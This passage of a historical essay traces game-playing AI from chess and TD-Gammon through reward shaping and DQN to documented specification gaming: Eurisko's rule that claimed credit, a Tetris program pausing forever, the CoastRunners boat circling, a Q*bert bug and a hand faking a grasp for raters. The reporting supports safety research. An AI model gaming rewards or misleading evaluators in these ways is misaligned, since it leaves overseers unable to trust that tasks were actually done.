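Some critics thought games themselves were the problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT when he began attacking AI in 1965, argued that a game is a closed world whose rules determine in advance what is relevant. In chess, a bishop's position always matters and its weight never does. A doctor with a coughing patient has no such rules to rely on. The patient's new parrot may be irrelevant, or it may have given the patient a lung infection. On this view, a program can master chess without doing the hardest part of ordinary thinking, which is noticing what matters.

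Dreyfus had also mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers arranged for him to play Mac Hack, and he lost. They announced in their newsletter that a ten-year-old could beat the machine, but the machine could beat Dreyfus. As Ensmenger says, the result had no bearing on Dreyfus's larger argument, since he had never claimed to be good at chess. The episode did show how readily people in the field would answer a question about intelligence with the outcome of a game.

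Dreyfus's argument is more about facts than goals. The doctor may know what would count as a cure and still not know which facts to look at. Someone writing a test for success has to both define the goal and decide which facts are relevant. McCarthy's river-crossing puzzle, which doesn't mention a bridge, is a small example of this. McCarthy spent years on the problem that Dreyfus thought researchers were avoiding.

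In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) objected to giving a machine a tidy description and asking it to reason. In a standard AI puzzle, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and the program receives facts about boxes, bananas and which objects are above others. The program can't use those facts to decide whether the bananas are rotten. Somebody has already looked at the scene and picked out what the task requires, and Brooks thought much of the intelligence lay in that step.

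Brooks supported this with the history of life. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish about 550 million and mammals about 250 million, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He concluded that moving and sensing must be the hard parts because they took nearly all of evolutionary history to develop, and that reasoning must be fairly simple once they are in place. He considered the objection that symbols were the crucial invention, after which progress became rapid, but answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own.

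The timetable is weak evidence about engineering. Evolution did not select for chess playing, so the long wait for chess players does not measure how hard the earlier steps were. Brooks's robots are more persuasive. Two of them, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars with four simple sensors each. One layer of control kept a car from hitting things, a second made it wander, and a third made it follow anything that moved. Together the layers made the car chase objects and stop short of them, though no part of its program contained the goal of chasing.

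Brooks had removed the stated goal from the machine, so the program could not state it badly. He still had to watch the cars and judge whether they were behaving well, which is easy for a toy car. Someone would also have to judge the work of a robot that looked after a house, and building it without symbols would not settle what good housekeeping is.

### What chess gave back

Defenders of computer chess can point to work that lasted. Alpha–beta pruning applies to any game in which two players alternate, and programmers have used both it and stored position scores in other settings. The manager of the Deep Blue project described chess as one of several ways to learn how large numbers of processors can work together on a problem. Brudno reports that researchers later used parallel methods first developed for chess to simulate protein folding. He also notes that Shannon wanted a machine's strategy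 to suit the strengths and weaknesses of a computer, and did not ask for it to play as people do. The programs did well by that standard.

Some of the most solid results came from endings with few pieces, where a computer doesn't need estimates. Because checkmate is exactly defined, the computer can work backwards from every possible checkmate, finding all the positions from which a player can force mate in one move, then in two, and so on. Experts learned from Thompson's tables that a rook defending against a queen could often run away from its king and hold out for up to 31 moves. They had long believed that it must stay close. In 1978 Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win the ending against Belle within the 50 moves that the rules allow. Browne failed, studied the ending, and captured the rook on the 50th move of his second attempt.

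Steady results in chess also helped AI survive. Ensmenger notes that tournaments were especially valuable after the Lighthill Report, a critical review for a British research council, led to funding cuts in the 1970s. Researchers working on language or reasoning had nothing comparable to show. In *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer (2001) called the work on games "one of the most successful and visible results of AI research".

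The *Dr. Dobb's* article, written a few years before Kasparov's defeat, shows how useful the rating scale was. It draws one straight line through the programs' ratings and another through the champions', and the two cross in 1997, the year Kasparov lost. The article then guesses that specialized hardware will bring the date forward to 1994, which made the prediction less accurate. It also warns that future challenges in speech, robotics and common-sense reasoning "lack this sort of crisp linear scale", and it counts working out what to measure as part of the problem.

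## 1988 to 2016: from winning a game to maximizing a reward

Samuel's checkers program adjusted its scoring formula whenever two successive scores differed. For almost thirty years, other researchers used similar methods without a good theory of why they worked. Richard Sutton, then at GTE Laboratories, provided the beginnings of one in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). He called Samuel's program the "earliest and best-known use" of the idea, but used a weather forecast to introduce it.

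### Learning from the next prediction

Suppose a forecaster estimates every day how likely it is to rain on Saturday, and gives 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The conventional way to learn is to wait until Saturday and compare each forecast with the weather. In *temporal-difference learning*, the forecaster corrects Monday's estimate on Tuesday by moving it part of the way towards the new one. If the correction is a tenth of the difference, the estimate for days like Monday rises from 50% to 52.5%. The forecaster waits for the weather only to correct the last estimate. If Friday's estimate was 80% and it rains, the estimate for days like Friday rises to 82%.

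In the form used for learning from rewards, the simplest version of the rule is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of situation s, meaning the total reward the learner can expect from then on. The next situation is s′, and r is the reward received on the way there. The step size α is the fraction of the difference to correct, and the forecaster used 0.1. The discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. In the weather example γ is 1, and r is 0 until Saturday, when it is 1 if it rains.

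A fuller version, TD(λ), also corrects earlier estimates, with smaller corrections for older ones. If λ is 0.5, a change in Wednesday's forecast affects Monday's estimate half as much as Tuesday's. Michie had similarly reasoned that a reward in MENACE should affect earlier moves less.

An estimate can be better to learn from than the true outcome, even when the outcome will soon be available. Sutton illustrates this with a game in which a player reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to a familiar one that the player loses from 90% of the time. This time the player happens to win. A learner that uses only outcomes will rate the unfamiliar position as excellent, since the player has won every game in which it occurred. A temporal-difference learner will rate it as poor because it led to a poor position. The familiar position's rating is based on many games, so it is better evidence than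 one lucky win.

Sutton's method also avoids a problem with Samuel's weight adjustments, which could have made his formula perfectly consistent by giving every position the same score. Sutton requires the last prediction in each sequence to agree with what actually happened, so a formula that predicted the same result for every position would be wrong as soon as a game ended differently.

He recommended the method for predicting events of any kind, including ones unrelated to a goal. His other examples include elections, the economy and a baseball pitch. The mathematics came partly from a checkers program, but it does not require a win condition.

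### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, applied temporal-difference learning to backgammon in the early 1990s. Each player moves 15 pieces around a board of 24 points according to rolls of two dice, and the first to remove all of them wins. A typical roll can be played in about 20 ways, and because the opponent's roll is unknown, the possibilities multiply by about 400 with each turn a program looks ahead. The deep searches that worked for chess were therefore impractical.

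Tesauro's TD-Gammon used a neural network, a formula with many adjustable weights arranged in layers. It estimated the probability of winning from 198 numbers describing the board. Sutton and Barto explain that the reward was zero at every step except when the game was won. With no discounting, the error to correct during a game was the change in the estimated probability from one position to the next.

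TD-Gammon learned by playing both sides. Its weights began as small random numbers, so it played terribly, and the first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves. It improved rapidly after a few dozen games. After 300,000 games, it was about as good as the best earlier programs, including Neurogammon, which had won the 1989 World Backgammon Olympiad. Tesauro had trained Neurogammon on experts' moves.

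Tesauro then added the specialized features he had designed for Neurogammon, and later a short search. TD-Gammon 1.0 lost to leading human players by 13 points over 51 games. Version 2.1 lost to one of them, Bill Robertie, by one point over 40 games, and version 3.0 beat another expert by 6 points over 20. Experts changed how they played some opening positions after studying the program's choices.

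None of this expert knowledge went into the reward. The designer gave even the first version some help, by including one input that marked a point with a single piece, which an opponent can hit, and another that marked a point with two or more, which is safe. But the program had to learn how much a safe point helped it win, whereas Samuel's program had treated a lead in pieces as good by definition.

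In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro places his program in a tradition that began with Shannon and Samuel. He writes that board games are complex enough to be challenging but easy to simulate, and that their inputs and performance measures are "clearcut and well defined". A crisp goal was therefore one of his reasons for choosing backgammon, as it had been one of Shannon's for choosing chess. Tesauro built TD-Gammon to explore ideas in reinforcement learning, a field that he acknowledges had so far had few practical successes with large real-world problems. He does not suggest that those problems also have crisp goals.

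Every completed game of backgammon also has a winner, however badly both sides play. TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself, could therefore start from random moves and still receive a reward at the end of each game. A robot that moves at random may never finish its task, and so may never receive a reward for finishing it.

### Goals as a single number

The *reward hypothesis* is the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. This is much broader than anything TD-Gammon needed. Sutton proposed the hypothesis in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. Researchers later disputed it, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions under which it is true in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023).

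Samuel's checkers program had no reward, so the idea of maximizing one did not come from checkers. Reinforcement learning took much of its language from the psychology of animal learning, where an experimenter gives a hungry rat or pigeon food for doing the right thing. In that setting, the experimenter's purpose is clearly different from the animal's reward.

Sutton and Barto argue that rewards have proved flexible in practice. In their examples, a designer rewards a walking robot in proportion to its forward motion, or gives a robot in a maze −1 for every step until it escapes. A robot that collects empty cans can receive +1 for each can, and perhaps a negative reward when somebody shouts at it. Sutton and Barto call any system that learns and acts this way an *agent*.

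Even simple rewards require care. One of their exercises gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot does not improve, because it earns a total of 1 whether it escapes in ten steps or ten thousand. Samuel had met the same difficulty when his program could not finish a won game with two kings against one. Discounting provides a sense of direction here too, because a faster escape scores higher. If γ is 0.9, escaping on the tenth step is worth about 0.39 and on the twentieth about 0.14.

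In a more detailed version of the can-collecting example, the robot also loses 3 points of reward whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it, which makes one rescue exactly as bad as missing three cans. The person who has to carry the robot to its charger might think a rescue is as bad as missing thirty. The reward hypothesis only requires that some suitable number exists, and a designer still has to find it.

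For chess, Sutton and Barto recommend a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for a draw or any unfinished position. They advise against rewarding the agent for capturing pieces or controlling the centre, because it might find a way to do those things without winning, such as taking the opponent's pieces "even at the cost of losing the game". In their view, the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it.

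Suppose a designer ignores this advice and gives 9 points for capturing a queen as well as 1 point for a win. A player who captures the queen and then loses gets 9 − 1 = 8, while a player who wins without capturing anything gets 1. The designer could raise the value of a win to 200, the value Shannon gave the king. Any win would then score higher than any loss, but a player with a certain win could still earn more by postponing checkmate to capture the remaining pieces. It could even let an enemy pawn become a queen in order to capture the queen.

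Shannon's formula gave 9 points for a queen, but only as an estimate of its value, which could be corrected after the program lost games. When a designer puts those 9 points into the reward, they become part of the goal, and further training will make the program better at collecting queens.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Designers often reward intermediate steps anyway, because an agent that receives no reward until the end may never learn. For example, a corridor might have 20 junctions, each with two exits, one of which leads back to the start. An agent that chooses at random has about one chance in a million of getting through on any attempt. Until it succeeds, every attempt brings the same reward, so it can't learn which turns are right. Sutton and Barto note that Minsky called this the "plateau problem" in 1961.

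The usual remedy is *reward shaping*, which means adding smaller rewards for progress. The name comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals by rewarding rough approximations to the behaviour he wanted, then gradually demanding more. Designers of learning programs often leave their extra rewards in place throughout training, so the agent has no incentive to move beyond the approximation.

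In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had an agent simultaneously learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that keeps falling over rarely reaches a distant goal, so in their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

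The circles made sense given the reward. When the goal is far away, riding a circle with a 20-metre radius brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back. At one point per metre of approach, each lap would add 40 points. The agent could ride any number of laps, but it would stop collecting points once it reached the goal.

The agent had to learn to balance to do this, so the training had partly worked. Randløv and Alstrøm could see the mistake at once, because it is easy to see whether a bicycle is making progress.

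### Bonuses that cancel out

In a lecture at the University of Toronto, Klassen reduces the bicycle's problem to four positions in a row, with the goal after the last. The agent loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for reaching the goal, so going straight from the first position to the goal earns −3 + 100 = 97. If the designer adds 3 points for every move forward, the direct route earns 106, but a move forward followed by a move back earns 2 − 1 = 1. An agent that goes back and forth a thousand times before finishing earns an extra 1,000 points, and it can always earn more by putting off the goal.

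The fix is to take back the 3 points whenever the agent moves backward. Moving forward and back then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the situation is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the usual reward plus a bonus:

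F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and his colleagues proved that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, where a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The reason is that almost everything cancels when the bonuses are added up. If the agent passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting, the total is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the final term shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

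The simplest case is without discounting, where the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). A cyclist who returns to the starting point has the same potential as before, just as a hiker who returns to a campsite has gained no height overall.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other kind of bonus can make the best policy worse in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment. They traced several known "bugs" in reward shaping to such bonuses.

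The theorem makes it possible to use piece values in chess without the danger that Sutton and Barto describe. The potential is the player's lead in material while the game is in progress, and zero once it is over. With no discounting, capturing a queen adds 9 points to the player's total and losing one subtracts 9. When the game ends, any remaining lead is subtracted too. The bonuses can guide a beginner towards useful captures, but they add nothing to the final total, which depends only on who won.

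The best potential would be the true value of each situation under perfect play, because the bonuses would then contain everything the agent needed to know about the future. Designers have to approximate that value. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent crossed a grid from one corner to the opposite one and lost 1 point per step. Its moves went in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A square 10 steps away had a potential of −12.5 and a square 9 steps away had −11.25, so a step closer earned a bonus of 1.25 and a step back lost the same amount.

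Sutton and Barto recommend leaving the reward unchanged and giving the agent an initial guess about the values of situations, which it can correct as it learns. Shannon used his evaluation function in a similar way.

The theorem guarantees that a correctly constructed bonus won't change which behavior is optimal under the designer's original reward, but not that that reward was a good one. If a can-collecting robot earns the most by tipping cans out of its bin and collecting them again, it will still earn the most that way after the designer adds such a bonus.

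In the 2018 edition of their textbook, Sutton and Barto write that translating a goal into a reward can be easy for a well-defined problem or a game with a score, but difficult for something like a household robot. They add that agents can find unexpected and even dangerous ways to obtain reward. In practice, they say, designers often work by trial and error, changing the reward if they dislike what the agent does. The real standard during this process is the designer's own judgement, which the reward is an attempt to write down.

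They also describe experiments in which an agent with limited time or information came closer to the designer's goal when it was rewarded for something other than that goal. Similarly, animals cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods, but evolution has given them a liking for certain tastes that usually leads them to eat well enough. In an environment full of sweets, the same liking can be harmful.

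### Atari and the score

Video games seemed to remove much of the work of designing rewards, because most of them already display a score. The Atari 2600, a home console sold from 1977 to 1992, had hundreds of games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling built the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets a learning program play these games on an ordinary computer, and described it in a 2013 journal article. Researchers could now test one method on dozens of tasks they had not designed themselves, an improvement on testing it only on backgammon.

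In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published results for a program called DQN (deep Q-network) on 49 Atari games. Sutton and Barto write that DQN, like TD-Gammon, combined a neural network with a temporal-difference method, and that TD-Gammon's success influenced the project. DQN received the screen as an 84 × 84 grid of brightness values, with the four most recent frames stacked so that it could detect motion. It estimated the future reward for each of up to 18 joystick actions and usually chose the action with the highest estimate.

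The team trained a separate copy of the network on each game, using the same design and settings, for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. They then averaged each copy's score over 30 sessions of up to five minutes. For comparison, a professional games tester practised each game for two hours and played about 20 rounds with the sound off. DQN beat the best earlier learning programs on all but 6 games and beat the tester on 22. On 29 games, it reached at least 75% of the tester's score, which the team counted as human-level play.

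Mnih and his colleagues reported DQN's real game scores but trained it on a simpler reward. Games differ enormously in how many points they award, which makes it hard to use one step size for all of them. The team therefore *clipped* the reward to +1 when the score rose, −1 when it fell, and 0 otherwise.

Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where each rally is worth one point and the first side to reach 21 wins. But suppose that in a shooting game an easy target is worth 10 points and a difficult one 200, and a player has time to hit either two easy targets or one difficult one. The two easy targets are worth 20 points in total, a tenth of what the difficult one is worth, but clipping reduces every hit to 1, so they earn twice the reward. DQN could therefore score lower on the benchmark by maximizing its training reward.

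Points also did not solve the problem of delayed rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, cross a rope and avoid a skull before earning anything, and DQN did about as well as a program that pressed buttons at random. A person can guess what to do from the key and locked door on the first screen, but DQN lacked that background knowledge and earned no points for partial progress.

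Many Atari games have no final victory and continue until the player runs out of lives. Their designers awarded points to people who also had other reasons to play. A player might want to see the next room or beat a friend, and would probably get bored with repeating one high-scoring trick for an hour. The designers could rely on players to understand what a game was about, so the points only had to make it more fun. In DQN's training, changes in the score were the entire objective. Programs later exploited several Atari games for points in ways the designers had presumably never considered.

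This was reasonable because Mnih and his colleagues wanted to know whether one learning system could master many different tasks without special adjustments. A high score was good evidence that it could, and they did not need the score to represent everything that makes Space Invaders worth playing.

In 2016 the AI company OpenAI released Gym, a free collection of tasks that included Atari games, board games, balancing a pole on a cart, and controlling simulated robots. All of them used the same interface, which returned a new observation, a reward, and whether the attempt had ended after each action. A researcher could switch from Pong to a walking robot by changing little more than the name of the task, without writing a reward for either. In Pong the reward came from the game's rules, but for many of the walking robots someone had chosen a formula that added points for moving forward and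 staying upright and subtracted some for effort. Another author could reasonably have chosen different weights.

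## 1981 to 2022: programs that scored well by doing the wrong thing

Before the simulated bicycle rode in circles in 1998, another program had already earned its reward in a way nobody wanted. It won a national war-game tournament in 1981 with a fleet that experienced players had jeered at. Later programs paused a game of Tetris forever, circled a lagoon instead of finishing a boat race, and collected nearly a million points from a fault in an Atari game.

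Some of these programs were scored on something other than winning, some benefited from a software fault, and some made moves that the rules allowed only because nobody had thought to forbid them.

### Eurisko's fleets

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote a program called Eurisko to discover new concepts and heuristics in fields as different as set theory and chip design. Its best-known success came in a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each entrant had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet, under more than 100 pages of rules. The designs of the two fleets usually decided the battle, so tactics hardly mattered.

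Lenat's *EURISKO* describes how the program altered a fleet, simulated a battle against an earlier one, looked for differences between the winner and the loser, and turned them into design rules for the next fleet. This took 1,300 hours of computing. Lenat read the results each morning and deleted rules he thought were wrong. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win.

The game's designers had calculated that about 20 huge ships made the best fleet, and most entrants brought something similar. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left the opponent with 15 ships and Eurisko with 81. Three exchanges later, the opponent had one ship and Eurisko had 46.

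Some features of the fleet made sense only because of the exact wording of the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit would leave 100, which was still enough.

Another ship was tiny, unarmed and so agile that no ordinary ship could hit it. If a battle went badly, Lenat could leave only this ship at the front, withdraw the others for repairs, and start again. He explained this to his opponent in the final, who surrendered without firing a shot.

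*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives another example. Every fleet had to keep some ships in the rear to carry fuel, and the rules explicitly allowed damaged ships to change places with them. Other players did this only in desperation. Lenat's fleet used warships as fuel carriers, so a damaged ship could swap with one that was ready to fight.

Lenat wanted a winning fleet and got one. He wrote that most of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes that might be of little use in real naval design, but that this was fine because the goal was to win the tournament. The organisers wanted a contest between believable navies, but their rules did not ensure one. Traveller was a harmless version of the badly scored war games that Wiener had warned about in 1960.

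For 1982 the organisers tried to close the loopholes by banning repairs, among other changes, but Eurisko won again with fast ships that had no armour. Lenat thought the new rules had created more loopholes than they removed. One of the new loopholes made it worthwhile to include a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the organisers told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, and he stayed away.

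### A rule that claimed the credit

Eurisko gave each of its heuristics a worth between 0 and 1000, meant to reflect how useful the heuristic had been. One of the first heuristics it created quickly reached 999, and at first Lenat could not see what was so good about it. After watching it closely, he realized that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

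Eurisko generated many new rules, and its scoring happened to favour this heuristic. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that the heuristic contained any idea of credit or deception, though Johnson wrote that it "had learned how to cheat".

Eurisko's heuristics could change the program's own code, including any safeguard Lenat added, so a better scoring formula would not have been enough to fix the problem. He eventually moved a small part of the code to where the heuristics could not change it. The chess and checkers programs had never had this problem, because no legal move in either game changes the record of who won.

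### Tetris on pause

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes an attempt to automate Nintendo games without a written goal for any of them. The programmer, Tom Murphy, briefly recorded himself playing each game. His program then searched the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for numbers that tended to go up, since these often track the score, the level or how far Mario has run. It tried many sequences of button presses and chose those that raised the numbers.

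A single number can be a misleading measure of progress. In Mario, the level number falls from 4 to 1 when the player advances from world 1 to world 2. Murphy's program therefore compared lists of numbers the way a dictionary orders words. It compared the worlds first, and the levels only if the worlds were the same, which correctly puts (2, 1) after (1, 4).

This worked well on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and very badly on Tetris. In Tetris, pieces fall and pile up, completed rows disappear, and the game ends when the pile gets too high. Placing a piece earns a few points immediately, and Murphy thought this was why the program stacked pieces as quickly as it could. It never completed a row. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and never resumed.

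The program only searched for ways to raise certain numbers, and Murphy had not told it to avoid losing. He had seen similar pauses in Bubble Bobble and suspected that pausing counted as modest progress because some numbers, such as the position in the music, kept rising. In that game the program once paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until it found a promising sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters. In Tetris, the pile had reached the top of the screen, so there were presumably no promising moves left to find.

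Tetris lets a player pause for as long as they like. The designers had no reason to set a limit, because people gain nothing by pausing for ever. But a limit would not have made Murphy's program good at Tetris, because the numbers it followed were a poor proxy for good play. Inferring a goal from a person's behaviour, as Murphy did, can leave out as much as writing one down. In The Karate Kid, for example, a player wins by lowering the opponent's health, but his program could not represent that goal because it only followed numbers that rise.

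### The boat that never finished

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, reports that researchers had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

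The trained agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat hit them. It drove in a large circle, timed to reach the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why circling can be the better choice. Suppose that finishing earns 10 points at step 50, that circling earns 1 point every 10 steps, and that the discount rate is 0.99 per step. At the start, the two plans are worth:

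- **Finishing:** 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.05
- **Circling for ever:** 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + … = 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.46

Circling has scored more than finishing by step 110, when the boat earns its eleventh point. If the finish is still 50 steps away after each circle, the comparison is the same each time, so the boat keeps circling.

With these numbers, no other discount rate would help. A lower rate reduces the value of later circles, but it also reduces the value of a finish 50 steps away, and finishing is never worth more than circling. A larger prize would work, since 16 points for finishing would be worth about 9.68 at the start, but the designer would have to know about the lagoon to choose that prize.

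CoastRunners is a clear case of a score that differs from winning. The race had a crisply defined goal, since a program could easily check whether a boat had crossed the finishing line. OpenAI trained its agent on the points instead, and its researchers assumed that the points measured racing. This is direct evidence that a ready-made score can keep people from asking what they want, at least within a game. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as reward shaping, which fits their effect on the agent, but the game's designers, not OpenAI, created them.

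OpenAI suggested letting agents learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to finish the race, or having people rate the agent's attempts. It also suggested inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. Clark and Amodei pointed out that this could fail too, because an agent might learn from racing games that driving off the road brings only a small penalty, and then apply that lesson where doing so has serious consequences.

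### Evolved programs and faulty software

In evolutionary computation, researchers generate many variants of a design or program, keep those with the highest scores, vary them again, and repeat, much as breeders select the fastest horses. They call the score *fitness*. The field is a useful comparison because it developed with little influence from chess or checkers.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers in digital evolution for stories about results that had surprised them, and published 32 of the 90 submissions in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Researchers had mostly passed such stories on by word of mouth, because once they had fixed the fault there seemed to be nothing to publish.

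In one of the stories, Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could move around, and scored them by their average speed over the ground. Some became tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly made them fast. The solution was to let each creature settle before measuring its speed. In another story, researchers used evolution to repair a list-sorting program, and tested whether the items in its output were in order. One evolved version returned an empty list, which has no items out of order.

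A third story comes from a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row noughts and crosses, played on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by choosing a square an enormous distance away. The opposing programs tried to extend their stored copy of the board to reach it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The player met a clear win condition, but the contest also depended on the other students' software, which the rules of noughts and crosses do not cover.

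A fault in an Atari game produced an even more lopsided result. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and completes a level by changing the colour of every cube. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s on Q\*bert and seven other games in *Back to Basics*. In each round, their program made 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, played a game with each, and combined the best 50 into the next network. They trained three networks per game, each for 10 hours on 400 processors.

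One of the Q\*bert networks completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the cubes began to blink and the score climbed towards a million, but the game did not move on to the second level.

The trick depended on how the game started, and it failed in 22 of 30 test games. The network averaged 263,242 points, with a spread of 433,050, while the other two Q\*bert networks averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The high average isn't typical of either the successes or the failures. If the 22 failures scored around 10,000 each, the eight successes must have averaged about 960,000.

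Chrabaszcz and colleagues also saw a trick that didn't rely on a bug. The player jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was close behind, and the enemy followed. The player lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so the player could repeat the jump. The researchers had let games continue after a death so that the method could find strategies spanning several lives.

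The researchers listed the exploits among their paper's contributions, as evidence that evolutionary methods find solutions that other methods miss. But judged by score alone, the first network would seem about 16 times as good at Q\*bert as the second, even though it had mostly found a fault in the game.

### From anecdotes to a research problem

In June 2016, six months before OpenAI described the boat, Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It named five problems for researchers to work on: reward hacking, harmful side effects, supervision when people can check only some of a system's work, safe exploration, and situations unlike those in training. They illustrated reward hacking with an imaginary cleaning robot that earns its reward whenever it sees no mess, and so might switch off its camera. Earlier researchers had usually fixed such faults one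 at a time, but Amodei and his colleagues asked for general methods of preventing them.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a benchmark for comparing such methods. It is a set of small test environments, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares. The agent receives a reward, while a second formula that it cannot see measures how well it does what the designers want.

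In one grid, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. A box stands in the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out, while a longer route leaves the box movable. Moving the box doesn't affect the visible reward, but the hidden formula subtracts 10 points for leaving it in a corner. Leike and colleagues tried two of the leading learning methods of the time on their grids. Both learned to earn the visible reward quite well but scored badly on the hidden formula when the two differed.

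This was almost inevitable, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents had no instructions about the box. The grids were meant for testing future methods, and to build them the researchers had to write, for each grid, an exact formula for the wishes that designers tend to leave out. Research on badly stated goals had thus returned to crisply defined goals and to small boards, which the paper compares to a chessboard. Leike and colleagues note that each formula fits its own grid and may not carry over to other versions of the same problem.

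By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming and sorted them by cause. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it when the bottom face of the red block was high off the ground. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. A better description of the goal would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one. It is easy to forget one of these conditions.

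Human judges can make mistakes too. In another example, people watched a simulated hand through a camera and rated how well it grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers had used human judgement instead of a written formula, but the agent was still rewarded for how the grasp looked.

### Are these just bugs?

Many of these cases look like ordinary programming mistakes. Once someone noticed that Sims's creatures were falling over, the remedy was simple. All complicated software has faults, and engineers find and fix them without concluding that goals are especially hard to state. The collections also can't show how common the problem is, because they include only striking failures, not the projects where a simple reward worked well.

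Krakovna and colleagues reply to one version of this objection, that faults in simulators don't matter because the real world has none. They discuss a simulated robot that was meant to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They call the underlying problem "a failure of abstraction", because the designer had made a false assumption about the simulated physics. Designers usually make such assumptions without realizing it. The designers of a real traffic-control system might assume that its software has no security holes, and a capable enough system could exploit one.

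Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, mention a case that did not involve a simulator. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit that would oscillate regularly. They had not considered the nearby computers, and the resulting circuit picked up radio signals from them instead of generating its own oscillation.

DeepMind's reply shows that better simulators won't remove this kind of mistake, but it does not show that the mistakes will be hard to notice or repair. Anyone watching the boat or the bicycle could see that something was wrong. The Traveller tournament is better evidence that repairs can fail. The organisers knew exactly which tactics they disliked and rewrote the rules to prevent them, but new tactics won a year later.

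### Stronger agents, worse results

Krakovna and colleagues had warned that small errors in a stated goal could matter more as learning methods improve. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, managing a diabetic patient's blood sugar, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks, each plausible but different from the "true" reward they had chosen.

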